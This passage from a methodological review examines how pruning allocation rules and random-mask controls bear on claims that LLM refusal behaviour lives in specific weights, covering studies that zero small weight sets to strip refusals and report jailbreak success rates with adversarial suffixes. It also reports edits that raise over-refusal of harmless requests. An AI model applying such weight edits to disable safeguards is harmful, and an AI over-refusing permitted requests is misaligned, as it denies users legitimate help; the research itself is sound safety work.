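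In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one global magnitude threshold to remove 70% of the weights in OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. This nearly emptied the value and output matrices in attention but left the query and key matrices relatively full, because the typical size of a weight differs between these modules. After retraining, the model predicted text worse than one from which they had removed 70% of every layer, so the weights that survived the global threshold were a poor guide to what the model needed. Someone judging by those weights would conclude that the model relies mainly on queries and keys.

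### Ranking within a module or a row

Taking the top 1% of each module gives every module an enrichment ratio of 1, apart from rounding. A chart of the number of selected weights in each layer then shows only the layer sizes. Such a mask can support a claim about which weights matter within a module, for example that the selected weights in the gate matrix matter more for refusals than the other weights in that matrix. To learn from the mask which modules matter more, the researcher would have to zero the selected weights in one module at a time and compare the effects.

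Ranking within each row, as Sun and colleagues do in Wanda, fixes the share of weights selected from every row as well as every layer. If a safety researcher selects the top 1% this way, the mask includes 1% of every row, so it cannot support a claim that safety depends on a few rows. It can still show which inputs each output depends on most.

Rounding can also distort very small masks. In Llama-3.1-8B, selecting 0.01% of each row would mean selecting 0.41 weights from a row of 4,096 and 1.43 weights from a down-matrix row of 14,336. Code that rounds down would select one weight from every down-matrix row and none from any other matrix, because the down-matrix rows are longer.

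The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the choice of score. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B using different comparison groups and measured perplexity, which was 5.68 before pruning.

| Score | Ranked within the matrix | Ranked within each row | Ranked within each column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

A column contains all the weights applied to the same input. Wanda multiplies the magnitude of each by the same input norm, which doesn't change their order, so Wanda and magnitude select exactly the same weights within a column. If a researcher ranked weights this way and reported that the two scores agreed on the safety region, the agreement would only reflect how Wanda is calculated.

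Sun and colleagues found that ranking weights within each row worked better than ranking them across the whole matrix for both scores, but they found no similar advantage in image classifiers. They measured general ability after removing the lowest-scoring weights, so their results do not establish that ranking by row is best for finding the weights behind refusals.

### Fixed counts and normalised scores

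Another option is to select the same number of weights from every module. Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2023), in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, call this a balanced allocation and use it to build random sparse networks. If a network has $L$ layers with $m_l$ weights each, and a fraction $p$ of all weights is to remain, each layer keeps

$$x = \frac{p}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l$$

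weights, or all of its weights if it has fewer than $x$.

Selecting the same number of weights from every module also fixes the allocation in advance, but it takes a larger fraction of the weights in small modules. If this rule selected 1% of the weights in a Llama-3.1-8B block, each of the seven modules would supply about 312,000. That is 7.4% of the key matrix and 0.53% of the gate matrix, so the key matrix would have an enrichment ratio of 7.4 even if the selection within it were random. Fixed counts, which one method for finding safety neurons uses, are useful for comparing the effects of equally large edits, but they can't show that small modules contain a disproportionate share of the safety-related weights.

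A researcher can also rescale the scores within each module and then apply one global threshold. In the last row of the example, each score is divided by its module's average, which removes any constant factor that makes all scores in a module larger. The allocation then depends on the shape of each module's score distribution. B supplies five of the six weights because a few of its scores are far above its average, while the high scores in A are closer together.

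Dividing each safety score by its module's average can remove a real effect along with the artefact. If every weight in a module matters more for refusals than weights elsewhere, the module's average rises too, and the division removes the difference. One remedy would be to divide by the module's average score on general-use text instead. A module with large scores on both kinds of data would then lose its advantage, but one whose scores rise only on harmful requests would keep it. If scores are larger on one dataset by the same factor in every module, the ranking does not change.

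### The argument for a global threshold

Jang and colleagues argue that global ranking is the most faithful way to prune, provided that the score estimates how much removing each weight would increase the model's error on text (its loss). Pruning aims to minimise this loss for a given number of remaining weights, which does not require removing the same share of weights from each layer.

Their score comes from a Taylor expansion of the loss. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, a change $\Delta\mathbf{w}$ in the weights changes the loss by approximately

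$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \mathbf{g}^\top \Delta\mathbf{w} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\mathbf{w}^\top H\,\Delta\mathbf{w}.$$

In a trained model the average gradient should be close to zero, so they drop the first term. They also ignore interactions between weights, which leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}w_i^2$ for setting weight $i$ to zero. Computing $H_{ii}$ for billions of weights is too expensive, so they substitute the average squared gradient, which the Adam optimizer already tracks:

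$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]\,w_i^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(g_i w_i)^2].$$

Every score is then an estimate in the same unit, a change in the loss of the whole model. Wanda and SparseGPT scores are not. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, prune each layer so that its own output changes as little as possible. For a layer with weights $W$ and inputs $X$, they look for a mask $M$ and adjusted weights $\widehat{W}$ that minimise

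$$\lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the weights entry by entry. They call the method "entirely local", since it uses no gradients from the rest of the model. An error of a given size may be harmless in one layer's output and damaging in another's, so these errors provide no basis for ranking weights across layers. Frantar and Alistarh remove the same share of every layer, choosing the weights in blocks of 128 columns. They decided against a fixed share for every single column because a few inputs carry unusually large and important features.

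Jang and colleagues think Wanda and SparseGPT use equal shares because their scores are local, and that a score estimating the global loss makes equal shares unnecessary. They tested this on OPT-125M, removing 90% of the weights in stages while the model continued training. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text.

| Score | Same share of every layer | Global threshold |
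|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 47.62 | 54.79 |
| First-order (weight times average gradient) | 56.32 | 54.30 |
| Second-order | 44.49 | 43.84 |

Global ranking made magnitude pruning much worse but slightly improved the results with the other two scores. With the second-order score, global ranking also did better than ATP, which changes the share of weights removed by an equal step from each block to the next (43.84 against 45.28).

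The evidence supports global ranking with a suitable score, but the gain of 0.65 for the second-order score is small and comes from a tiny model. Jang and colleagues also report strong results on larger models, including a perplexity of 19.67 for Llama-2-7B after removing 99% of its weights. Those runs combine the global threshold with gradual pruning and long retraining, so they do not isolate the effect of the comparison group.

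The argument partly applies to safety research. In Jang and colleagues' first-order score, examples with opposite signs can cancel. They cannot cancel in the second-order score, which averages the square of $g_i w_i$, or in Wei and colleagues' safety score, which averages its absolute value, so the safety score is closer to the second-order score. But safety researchers select the highest-scoring weights. Setting one of these to zero is a large change, which makes a local approximation less reliable.

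Even a perfectly accurate score would not show where safety is located. In Llama-3.1-8B, several query heads share each value head, so a typical value weight may matter more than a typical output weight, for ordinary text as well as for refusals. That would be a reason to keep more of the value weights when shrinking the model, but not evidence that safety resides in the value matrices, because a global mask for cooking recipes might divide its weights among the matrices in the same way. The argument for global ranking is that it finds weights the model needs. A claim about location also requires evidence that refusals depend on those weights more than other behaviour does.

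### When equal shares starve a small layer

Biswas provides the clearest evidence that equal shares can be harmful. The attack detector described earlier sorts network traffic into 34 types. It has three weight matrices, and the first, which receives the input, is the smallest. Biswas removed about 80% of the weights in several ways, briefly retrained the detector, and averaged the results over five independently trained copies.

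| Rule | First layer | Second layer | Final layer | Average per-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 192 | 24,576 | 4,352 | 0.542 |
| Same share of every layer | 38 | 4,915 | 870 | 0.271 |
| Same share, but first layer left whole | 192 | 4,915 | 870 | 0.529 |
| Global threshold | 136 | 2,598 | 3,090 | 0.527 |

Keeping another 154 weights in the first layer restored almost all of the lost performance. Equal shares seriously damaged the detection of 17 of the 34 traffic types, compared with two when the first layer stayed whole and none under the global threshold. A coarse test of telling attacks from harmless traffic would have missed this damage, because the damaged detector scored slightly higher than the original on one common measure. It scored higher because it labelled most traffic as an attack, including 82% of harmless records, up from 32%.

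Biswas then varied the pruning of only the first layer, keeping the other layers 80% pruned. The average score was 0.487 with 96 first-layer weights left, 0.074 with 19 and 0.016 with 10. To check that this was not specific to convolutional networks, Biswas repeated the test on a fully connected network whose input layer had 9,984 weights. It scored 0.547 with 998 of those weights left and 0.230 with 38.

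The number of surviving weights alone does not explain the damage. With 38 first-layer weights left, a detector with 32 filters lost 0.047, but one with 128 filters lost 0.318. In the narrower network, 28 of the 32 filters still had at least one connection to the input, compared with 38 of 128 in the wider one. Each filter has three weights, so removing 80% of the layer's weights at random would leave a filter connected with probability $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, however many filters there were. Making the layer wider therefore doesn't protect it from a uniform rule.

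The same failure is less likely in a large language model, partly because the layers are so large. Even the key matrix in a Llama-3.1-8B block has 4.2 million weights. Llama models also lack the batch normalisation that largely caused the detector's failure. Batch normalisation relies on stored averages of each filter's output, and those averages were wrong after retraining with so few connections. Recomputing them, without changing any weight, reduced the loss in score from 0.271 to 0.039. Llama models store no such averages because they normalise each token's numbers afresh.

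Biswas's experiment still shows that allocation can change a model's behaviour when the score and the total number of selected weights stay the same. It also shows why a successful global mask is weak evidence of location. The final layer held 15% of the original weights but 53% of those that survived the global threshold. The scores were magnitudes, so this concentration reflects where the large weights were. Global ranking doesn't always protect small layers, and Biswas cites earlier work in which it removed whole layers at higher sparsity.

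### Rules between equal shares and a global threshold

Researchers who prune networks have designed allocation rules that treat small layers more gently than equal shares do. The Erdős–Rényi rule, named after a model of random graphs, uses only the dimensions of each matrix. It sets the density $d_l$, the fraction of weights that layer $l$ keeps, in proportion to

$$d_l \propto \frac{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}},$$

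where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Multiplying by the size of the matrix shows that the number of weights kept is proportional to $n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}$. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, extended the rule to convolutional layers with filters of width $w$ and height $h$, which gives the Erdős–Rényi-kernel rule:

$$d_l \propto \frac{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}} + w + h}{n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}\, w\, h}.$$

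In a Llama-3.1-8B block, the basic rule would give the key matrix 6.25% of the selected weights (an enrichment ratio of 3.25) and each MLP matrix 22.5% (a ratio of 0.84). These ratios would be the same whatever the scores were.

Evci and colleagues found that the allocation alone can improve a network. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, with fixed random masks that removed 80% of its weights. Accuracy was 70.6% with equal shares and 72.1% with the Erdős–Rényi-kernel rule, although neither mask used any information about individual weights. However, the network with the Erdős–Rényi-kernel rule needed 42% of the original computation, compared with 23% for equal shares. In *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026), which used Evci and colleagues' method of moving connections during training, the same rule raised accuracy from 88.28% to 90.83% with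 about 95% of the weights removed.

LAMP, or layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning, does use the weights. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, sort each layer's weights from smallest to largest magnitude and give the weight at position $u$ the score

$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{W_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} W_v^2}.$$

The denominator includes the weight itself and all the larger weights in its layer. The score is therefore the fraction of the layer's remaining squared magnitude that would be lost by removing this weight after all the smaller ones. One global threshold on these scores then determines how many weights each layer keeps. Within a layer, the scores still rank weights by magnitude.

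The largest weight in every layer scores 1, so LAMP always keeps at least one weight in each layer. The $k$th largest weight scores at most $1/k$, because its square is the smallest of the $k$ squares in the denominator. A threshold of 0.001 can therefore select at most 1,000 weights from any layer, however large. As a result, layers tend to have similar counts when the mask is small. Lee, Park and colleagues observed roughly equal counts when they pruned VGG-16 to a few per cent of its weights or less. If the scores in the two-module example were weight magnitudes, LAMP would select three weights from each module, giving the same mask as the fixed-count rule.

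On EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, LAMP reached 88.1% accuracy with 1.44% of the weights left, compared with 77.8% for the Erdős–Rényi-kernel rule. But a safety study that used LAMP to select a small mask would tend to find small modules enriched, because LAMP would select nearly as many weights from them as from large modules.

OWL, short for outlier weighed layerwise sparsity, is a rule for language models that Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024. It measures how many of a layer's Wanda scores are far above the layer's average $\bar{S}_l$:

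$$D_l = \frac{\text{number of weights in layer } l \text{ with } S_{ij} > M\,\bar{S}_l}{\text{number of weights in layer } l}.$$

$M$ is a chosen multiple, such as 5. OWL sets the share of weights removed from layer $l$ in proportion to $1 - D_l$, so layers with more outliers lose a smaller share. It keeps each layer's share within a narrow band around the overall target. Multiplying all the scores in a layer by the same number does not change $D_l$, so OWL avoids the simplest scale problem. Jang and colleagues describe the gains from such rules as steady but modest.

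OWL uses ordinary text to identify outliers, so a safety mask that used its allocation would reflect a pattern based on general ability. Any of these rules can be sensible for pruning, but researchers who use one should report the allocation it would give a random mask, so that readers can compare that allocation with the pattern attributed to safety.

### Matching the comparison group to the question

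| Question | Suitable comparison group | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights have the largest estimated effect on refusals? | Whole network, with a score that estimates the change in loss | The same weights may matter just as much for ordinary text |
| Which modules contain more safety-related weights than their size predicts? | Whole network, ranked separately on safety data and general-use data | Enrichment ratios may change with the threshold, and magnitude or Wanda scores may not be comparable across modules |
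| Which weights matter most inside a given module? | That module | The allocation is fixed, so it gives no evidence of location |
| Which inputs does each output rely on when the model refuses? | Single row | No row can stand out, and rounding can distort very small masks |
| Which module affects refusals most when edits are equally large? | Fixed count per module | The edit changes a much larger fraction of a small module |
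| Which modules have a few scores far above the rest? | Whole network, after normalising scores within modules | A module whose scores are all high can disappear from the mask |
| How many weights can be removed with little loss of general ability? | Whole network with a second-order score, or an allocation rule such as LAMP | Good performance after pruning says nothing about where safety lies |

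## Controls that separate layer allocation from weight identity

Every mask has a layer allocation (how many weights it includes in each layer) and a weight identity (which weights they are). If a model stops refusing after researchers zero the weights in a mask, either could be the reason. Researchers can separate the two by building a second mask with the same allocation but randomly chosen weights. If the random mask has the same effect as the original, the importance scores contributed nothing beyond the allocation.

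### Shuffling masks within layers

Two groups ran this test independently in 2020, using image classifiers. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) studied four methods that prune a network before training: SNIP, magnitude, GraSP and SynFlow. SynFlow, which Tanaka and colleagues designed to avoid layer collapse, uses no data and scores each weight by the magnitudes of the weights on all paths through it. For each method, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues computed a mask, shuffled it within each layer, and trained the pruned network in full. They used ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) with five random seeds, and ResNet-18 on the larger TinyImageNet with three.

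All four methods were at least as accurate after shuffling as before. Their advantage over uniform random pruning therefore seems to come from the layer proportions alone, and it was sometimes large. In ResNet-18, SNIP could remove 89.3% of the weights without losing accuracy, while random pruning could remove 20%.

Magnitude pruning can prune layers in useful proportions by accident when the initial spread of each layer's weights depends on its width. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same initial spread, magnitude pruning removed the same share of each layer and did no better than random pruning.

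Shuffling can also change how the selected weights are distributed across neurons. At the highest sparsity where magnitude pruning after training still matched the full network, SynFlow had completely cut off 31% of the neurons in ResNet-20. Shuffling reduced this to 1%, and at more extreme sparsities it improved SynFlow's accuracy. Similarly, if a safety mask fills a few rows of a matrix, a layer-matched control would spread the same number of weights over all the rows.

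In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the correct data. SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets performed as well as they did with masks chosen using the correct data. (A lottery ticket keeps the weights that are largest after training but resets them to their initial values.) Rearranging the masks within each layer didn't reduce performance either.

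They then dropped the scores and set the allocation by a formula. In a ResNet with $L$ layers, they kept a share of the weights in layer $l$ proportional to $(L-l+1)^2 + (L-l+1)$, which falls with depth, and chose the weights within each layer at random. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-32, which scored 94.62% unpruned.

| Mask | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
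| SNIP | 92.81 | 91.20 | 87.94 |
| GraSP | 92.79 | 91.80 | 89.21 |
| Lottery tickets | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| Random, share kept falls with depth | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Random, same share of every layer | 91.78 | 90.06 | 86.52 |
| Random, share kept rises with depth | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The three random masks use no information about individual weights and differ only in how they allocate weights across layers. One matches the specialised methods, and another reduces the network to chance accuracy on a ten-class task.

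These results change once a network has been trained. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling lowers accuracy when the mask comes from magnitude pruning after training, and that SNIP and SynFlow masks become more sensitive to shuffling the later in training they are computed. Su and colleagues tested a method that keeps the trained weights. When they kept its mask but shuffled the surviving weights' values within each layer, ResNet-32's accuracy fell from 94.14% to 92.38% with 90% of the weights removed. Safety researchers score trained models and usually zero weights without retraining, so weight identity should matter more in their work than it did in these experiments.

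Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, looked for an explanation in the weights that remain after pruning. They used Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, to measure how far each layer's weight distribution moved. For SNIP on ResNet-20, shuffling within layers moved the distribution by 0.015 on average, and uniform random pruning moved it by 0.048. They suggest that networks with similar weight distributions reach similar accuracy, but do not claim this is the full explanation.

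The measurement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Both procedures pick weights at random from a layer of an untrained network, so the surviving weights should have the same distribution. The gap probably comes from counting the removed weights as zeros, since shuffling preserves the number removed from each layer and uniform pruning does not. The underlying idea is still plausible, because the weights in a layer are random draws from one distribution before training, so there may be little reason to prefer one over another.

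Later work showed that individual weights can matter even then. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, learn a probability of keeping each weight. They adjust all the probabilities together so that the pruned network's outputs stay close to the full network's, whereas SNIP scores each weight as if it were the only one removed. With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, their method reached 80.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.18% for SynFlow and 67.73% for SNIP.

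The method's layer proportions were similar to SynFlow's, but shuffling within layers lowered its accuracy, so the gain came from choosing better weights. The main version prunes after a short period of training, but a variant that prunes the untrained network was also sensitive to shuffling. Arora and Teuscher tested only image classifiers.

### Four controls in order of strictness

The same idea gives a series of random masks for testing a safety region. In the table, "layer" means a whole transformer block, and each control also preserves everything the less strict ones preserve.

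| Control | What it copies from the mask | Explanation it removes | An explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Total number of weights | Zeroing this many weights anywhere has the same effect | The mask takes more from sensitive blocks |
| Layer-matched | Number in each block | The effect depends only on depth | The mask takes more from sensitive modules |
| Module-matched | Number in each matrix | The effect depends only on how much each matrix loses, including any influence of its size | The mask contains unusually large weights |
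| Module- and magnitude-matched | Number in each matrix at each level of magnitude | Zeroing equally large weights in the same matrices has the same effect | The weights matter for general ability as well as refusals |

A layer-matched control can draw its weights from very different modules than the mask does. Suppose a mask takes 1% of every block in Llama-3.1-8B, all of it from the value matrices. The layer-matched control would have about 2% of its weights in the value matrices and 81% in the MLP. If the mask has a larger effect than this control, the reason could be that value matrices are sensitive to damage regardless of which of their weights are zeroed. The module-matched control rules out this explanation.

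Matching on magnitude matters because most importance scores depend partly on the size of the weight. If the weights in a matrix follow a normal distribution, the largest 1% account for about 8.4% of the sum of squared weights, while a random 1% accounts for about 1%. Zeroing the largest weights could therefore have more effect just because it changes the matrix more. To build the control, a researcher sorts each matrix's weights into narrow ranges of magnitude, counts the masked weights in each range, and draws the same number at random from that range. Orgad and colleagues used a magnitude-matched control in a pruning study that the next section covers.

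Strict controls can share many weights with the mask. In the earlier two-layer example, the global threshold selected 931 of the small layer's 1,000 weights. A random choice of 931 weights from the same layer would include about 867 of those 931, so the two masks would have similar effects even if the scores were perfect. A study should therefore report the overlap, and it can measure the effect of weight identity only in layers with enough unselected weights.

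### How much allocation explains in a perplexity test

Eswar and colleagues ran matched controls on large language models, first for general ability and then for refusals. In the first test, they ranked all 1.38 million rows of Llama-3.1-8B together, zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% without retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They ranked rows by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and also by integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a zero input to the real one. For each layer-matched control, they zeroed the same number of rows in each layer as in the original mask, but chose the rows at random.

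| Mask of 30% of rows | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rows zeroed | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| Uniform random | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |
| LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Layer-matched control for LRP | 459 | 649 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Layer-matched control for integrated gradients | 1,301 | 3,239 |

Lower values are better, since the aim was to find rows the model doesn't need. LRP did far better than uniform random selection, but its control did better still, so LRP's choice of rows within layers added nothing. For integrated gradients, the control was 13 times worse than the mask on Llama, so it mattered which rows the method chose within layers.

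The share due to allocation can be recalculated from the published figures. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average loss per token, which makes it a natural scale for the comparison:

$$\frac{\ln 762{,}286 - \ln 1{,}301}{\ln 762{,}286 - \ln 98} \approx 0.71.$$

Allocation therefore explains about 71% of the improvement from integrated gradients on Llama and 74% on Qwen. The same calculation for LRP gives 109% on Llama and 101% on Qwen.

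These percentages depend on a very poor baseline, the uniform random mask. It left Llama-3.1-8B with a higher perplexity than uniform guessing would give. Uniform guessing would give about 128,000, because the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Using uniform guessing as the baseline lowers allocation's share for integrated gradients on Llama to 64%.

The difference between 830 and 459 is also too small to prove that LRP picks worse rows than chance. Eswar and colleagues give only one figure for each layer-matched control, and LRP's own result ranged from 782 to 1,092 as they varied the amount of text used for scoring. But a separate test also suggests that LRP's ranking is poor at this cut-off, because perplexity fell to 119 when they averaged that ranking with a randomly shuffled one.

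These comparisons are fair only if the masks are the same size. The paper reports a perplexity of 28.0 after removing the rows that only LRP places in the lowest 30%, and 66.1 with a mask based on the average of the two rankings. It concludes that the first mask is better. Defined this way, however, the first mask would hold only about 10% of the rows, judging by the reported overlap between the methods. Removing 10% of rows by the averaged ranking gives 16.2, so its apparent disadvantage would disappear at equal size.

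These results concern the lowest-ranked rows, while safety researchers mostly select the highest-ranked. Eswar and colleagues also zeroed the top 30% of rows in Llama, but both masks and both controls pushed perplexity above 480,000. That is worse than uniform guessing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of allocation from that of identity. Separating them would require a much smaller mask.

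The paper does not define "layer" where it describes the controls. Elsewhere it counts 224 layers in the 32 blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, seven per block, which suggests that the controls match each matrix separately. But it also describes the controls as random rows "at the same depths", which could mean blocks. Matrix size could explain some of the allocation's success if the controls match matrices, but not if they match only blocks, because all the blocks are the same size.

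### Identity matters more in the refusal test

In the second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmful requests. They scored each row by how strongly it favoured compliance, separately for 64 harmful requests and 64 matched harmless ones. They converted the scores to percentile ranks within each layer, subtracted the harmless rank from the harmful one, and penalised rows that matter for ordinary text. They then tested 36 combinations of penalty and mask size. Among those that met limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless requests, they chose the one that refused the most harmful requests.

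For each of five kinds of harm, the experiment compared the LRP mask with three layer-matched controls on 500 harmful requests. The last column comes from a separate run to find the best mask size for uniform random rows under the same limits.

| Kind of harm | Rows zeroed | Refusals, LRP mask | Refusals, average of three controls | Highest control | Uniform random at its best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
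| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.384 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.360 | 0.298 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.120 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.066 |

The LRP mask beat every control by a wide margin, so the number of rows zeroed in each layer cannot explain its effect. Ranking within layers had already removed differences in score scale, which may explain the contrast with the perplexity test. That test pooled raw scores, so allocation could have a larger effect.

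The size of the LRP mask's advantage is harder to interpret because it depends on the baseline. The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate requests, and the controls lowered this to 27.4%. With the LRP mask, the refusal rate was about 33 percentage points higher than the unedited model's and 54 points higher than the controls'.

The controls for medical and legal requests may have broken the model. In the perplexity test, zeroing a random 10% of rows raised perplexity from 10.6 to about 40,000. A model in that state produces gibberish, which a refusal classifier is unlikely to count as a refusal. Eswar and colleagues do not report perplexity for the layer-matched controls. Uniform random rows at their best size make a fairer comparison because the resulting model had to stay within the perplexity limit. It refused 12.0% of medical requests, compared with 74.2% for the LRP mask in the same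 run.

The LRP mask may also succeed partly because the penalty steers it away from rows that are important for ordinary text, while the random controls have no such protection. To isolate the rows' connection with refusals, researchers could draw control rows from the same layers with the same importance for ordinary text. This comparison would still test weight identity, but it would separate rows that affect refusals from rows that are merely safe to remove.

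Even with that control, the LRP rows would not be the only ones that work. On hate requests, masks from LRP reached a refusal rate of 0.824, and masks from integrated gradients reached 0.844. The top 1% of rows from each method overlapped by 5.9% of all the rows in either set, so each set shared about 11% of its rows with the other. Two random sets would share about 1%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusals, so outperforming random masks does not show that a set of rows is a unique safety region.

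The edit also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. On a harder set of these, the refusal rate rose from about 30% to 78% with the LRP mask for hate and 88% with the mask for crime, although the model refused fewer than 1% of the matched harmless requests with either mask. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 51% to about 29% with the hate mask and 19% with the crime mask. The layer-matched comparison covers only harmful requests, so it does not show how much of this over-refusal depends on the particular rows.

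### A control based on size alone

Some layers may really matter more than others, so a layer-matched control that works as well as the mask does not prove that the allocation is an artefact. Eswar and colleagues found that LRP and integrated gradients give early and middle blocks more importance, so their lowest-ranked rows tend to come from later blocks, whereas a uniform random mask also destroys 30% of the early blocks. Since the blocks are equal in size, the model may well just tolerate damage better in the later ones.

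Modules within a block differ in size. A size-only control, which allocates weights by module size alone and then selects them at random, would show how much this matters. One way to build it is to group the modules by size, count the masked weights in each group, and divide that count evenly among the group's modules.

Llama-3.1-8B has three such groups: 64 key and value matrices, 64 query and output matrices, and 96 MLP matrices. Suppose a mask selects 1% of the block weights, with a fifth of the selected weights in the value matrices of the late blocks and none in other key or value matrices. The size-only control would spread that fifth over all 64 key and value matrices, giving each about 218,000 selected weights, or 5.2% of the matrix. This keeps the mask's concentration in small matrices but removes its concentration in value matrices and late blocks.

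If this control had nearly the same effect as a module-matched control, size would be enough to explain the allocation's success. If it did much worse, the allocation would contain useful information about depth or module type. A uniform random mask cannot distinguish these cases because it never favours small modules, whereas importance scores may.

Pruning research offers close precedents. Evci and colleagues used the Erdős–Rényi-kernel rule to build random masks that depend only on each layer's dimensions, and Su and colleagues used a formula that depends on each layer's depth. Eswar and colleagues did not include a size-only control, so their results don't show how much of the allocation that succeeded in the perplexity test follows from module size.

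In this model, the control cannot distinguish an effect of size from an effect of matrix type, because only the key and value matrices are small. Repeating the test on Llama-2-7B would help, because its four attention matrices are all the same size. If a concentration in the key and value matrices appeared in both models, size alone could not explain it.

### How many random masks are enough

Three random controls are too few for a conventional significance test. A permutation test compares the real mask with $m$ random ones. If $b$ of them do at least as well as the real mask, the p-value is

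$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

If weight identity made no difference, the real mask would be another random draw, and with three controls it would come first out of four a quarter of the time. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/4 = 0.25$, however large the gap between the real mask and the controls. To reach 0.05, the real mask has to beat 19 controls, and to reach 0.01 it has to beat 99.

Eswar and colleagues report 95% intervals for their refusal rates, with a margin of at most 4.4 percentage points for 500 requests. These intervals account for variation across samples of requests but not across random masks, and the variation across masks can be large. In the perplexity test, the researchers zeroed 5% of Llama's rows using random scores, taking them from the bottom of the ranking in one condition and from the top in the other. Both selections are uniformly random, yet average perplexity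 over three seeds was 5,647 in one condition and 101 in the other.

The gaps in the refusal test are still informative, but using their size requires an assumption about how control results vary. For hate, the published average and maximum limit the possible values of the three control rates. If control rates are normally distributed, the one-sided p-value for the LRP mask is between about 0.02 and 0.07.

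Ranking first for all five kinds of harm also adds some evidence. If the five comparisons were independent, the probability of ranking first in every one by chance would be $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.001. The true probability is higher because the comparisons use the same model and masks for related harms share rows. Running more controls would remove the need to assume independence. With 500 requests each, 19 controls would require 9,500 responses for each kind of harm.

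## Checking claims based on pruning

In 2024, Wei and colleagues started a line of research in which researchers set a small group of a chat model's weights to zero and infer from the result how the model stores its safety behaviour. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it has stopped refusing. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, returned to refusals, studying how memory faults might weaken a model stored on a phone or similar device. They concluded that the down matrices are the most safety-sensitive part. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the approach by pruning weights tied to unsafe behaviour, using a score that needs no gradients.

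The first three studies differ in how they ranked the weights and in what they compared their masks with.

| | Wei and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues | Karamat and Chamon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama-2-7B-chat and 13B-chat | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
| Behaviour removed | Refusals | Harmful answers | Refusals |
| Score | SNIP, absolute | SNIP, signed | Wanda |
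| Share of weights zeroed | Under 3% | 0.0005% to 0.001% | 0.04% to 2.95% |
| Comparison group | Single row | Not stated, but not a single row | Not stated for the main test |
| Random control for the mask | None | Matched by module and magnitude | None |

### Which weights competed with each other

Wei and colleagues computed their set difference separately for each row of each matrix. The table gives results for some of their masks on Llama-2-7B-chat. Before pruning, the model answered none of the harmful requests in ordinary use and had an accuracy of 0.58.

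| Share of weights zeroed | Attack success, ordinary use | With adversarial suffix | With manipulated sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63% | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.86% | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 2.41% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 2.99% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

On the 13B model, zeroing 1.72% of the weights raised attack success in ordinary use to 0.96 and left accuracy at 0.54. The raw accuracy figures understate the loss of general ability, because random guessing on the six question sets would score about 0.375. The 7B model's fall from 0.58 to 0.51 is therefore a loss of about a third of its advantage over guessing.

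Weights were compared only with others in the same row, so a global threshold cannot have produced these results. This method also guaranteed that the top-scoring weights would be spread evenly over rows and layers, so the even spread is not a finding about refusals.

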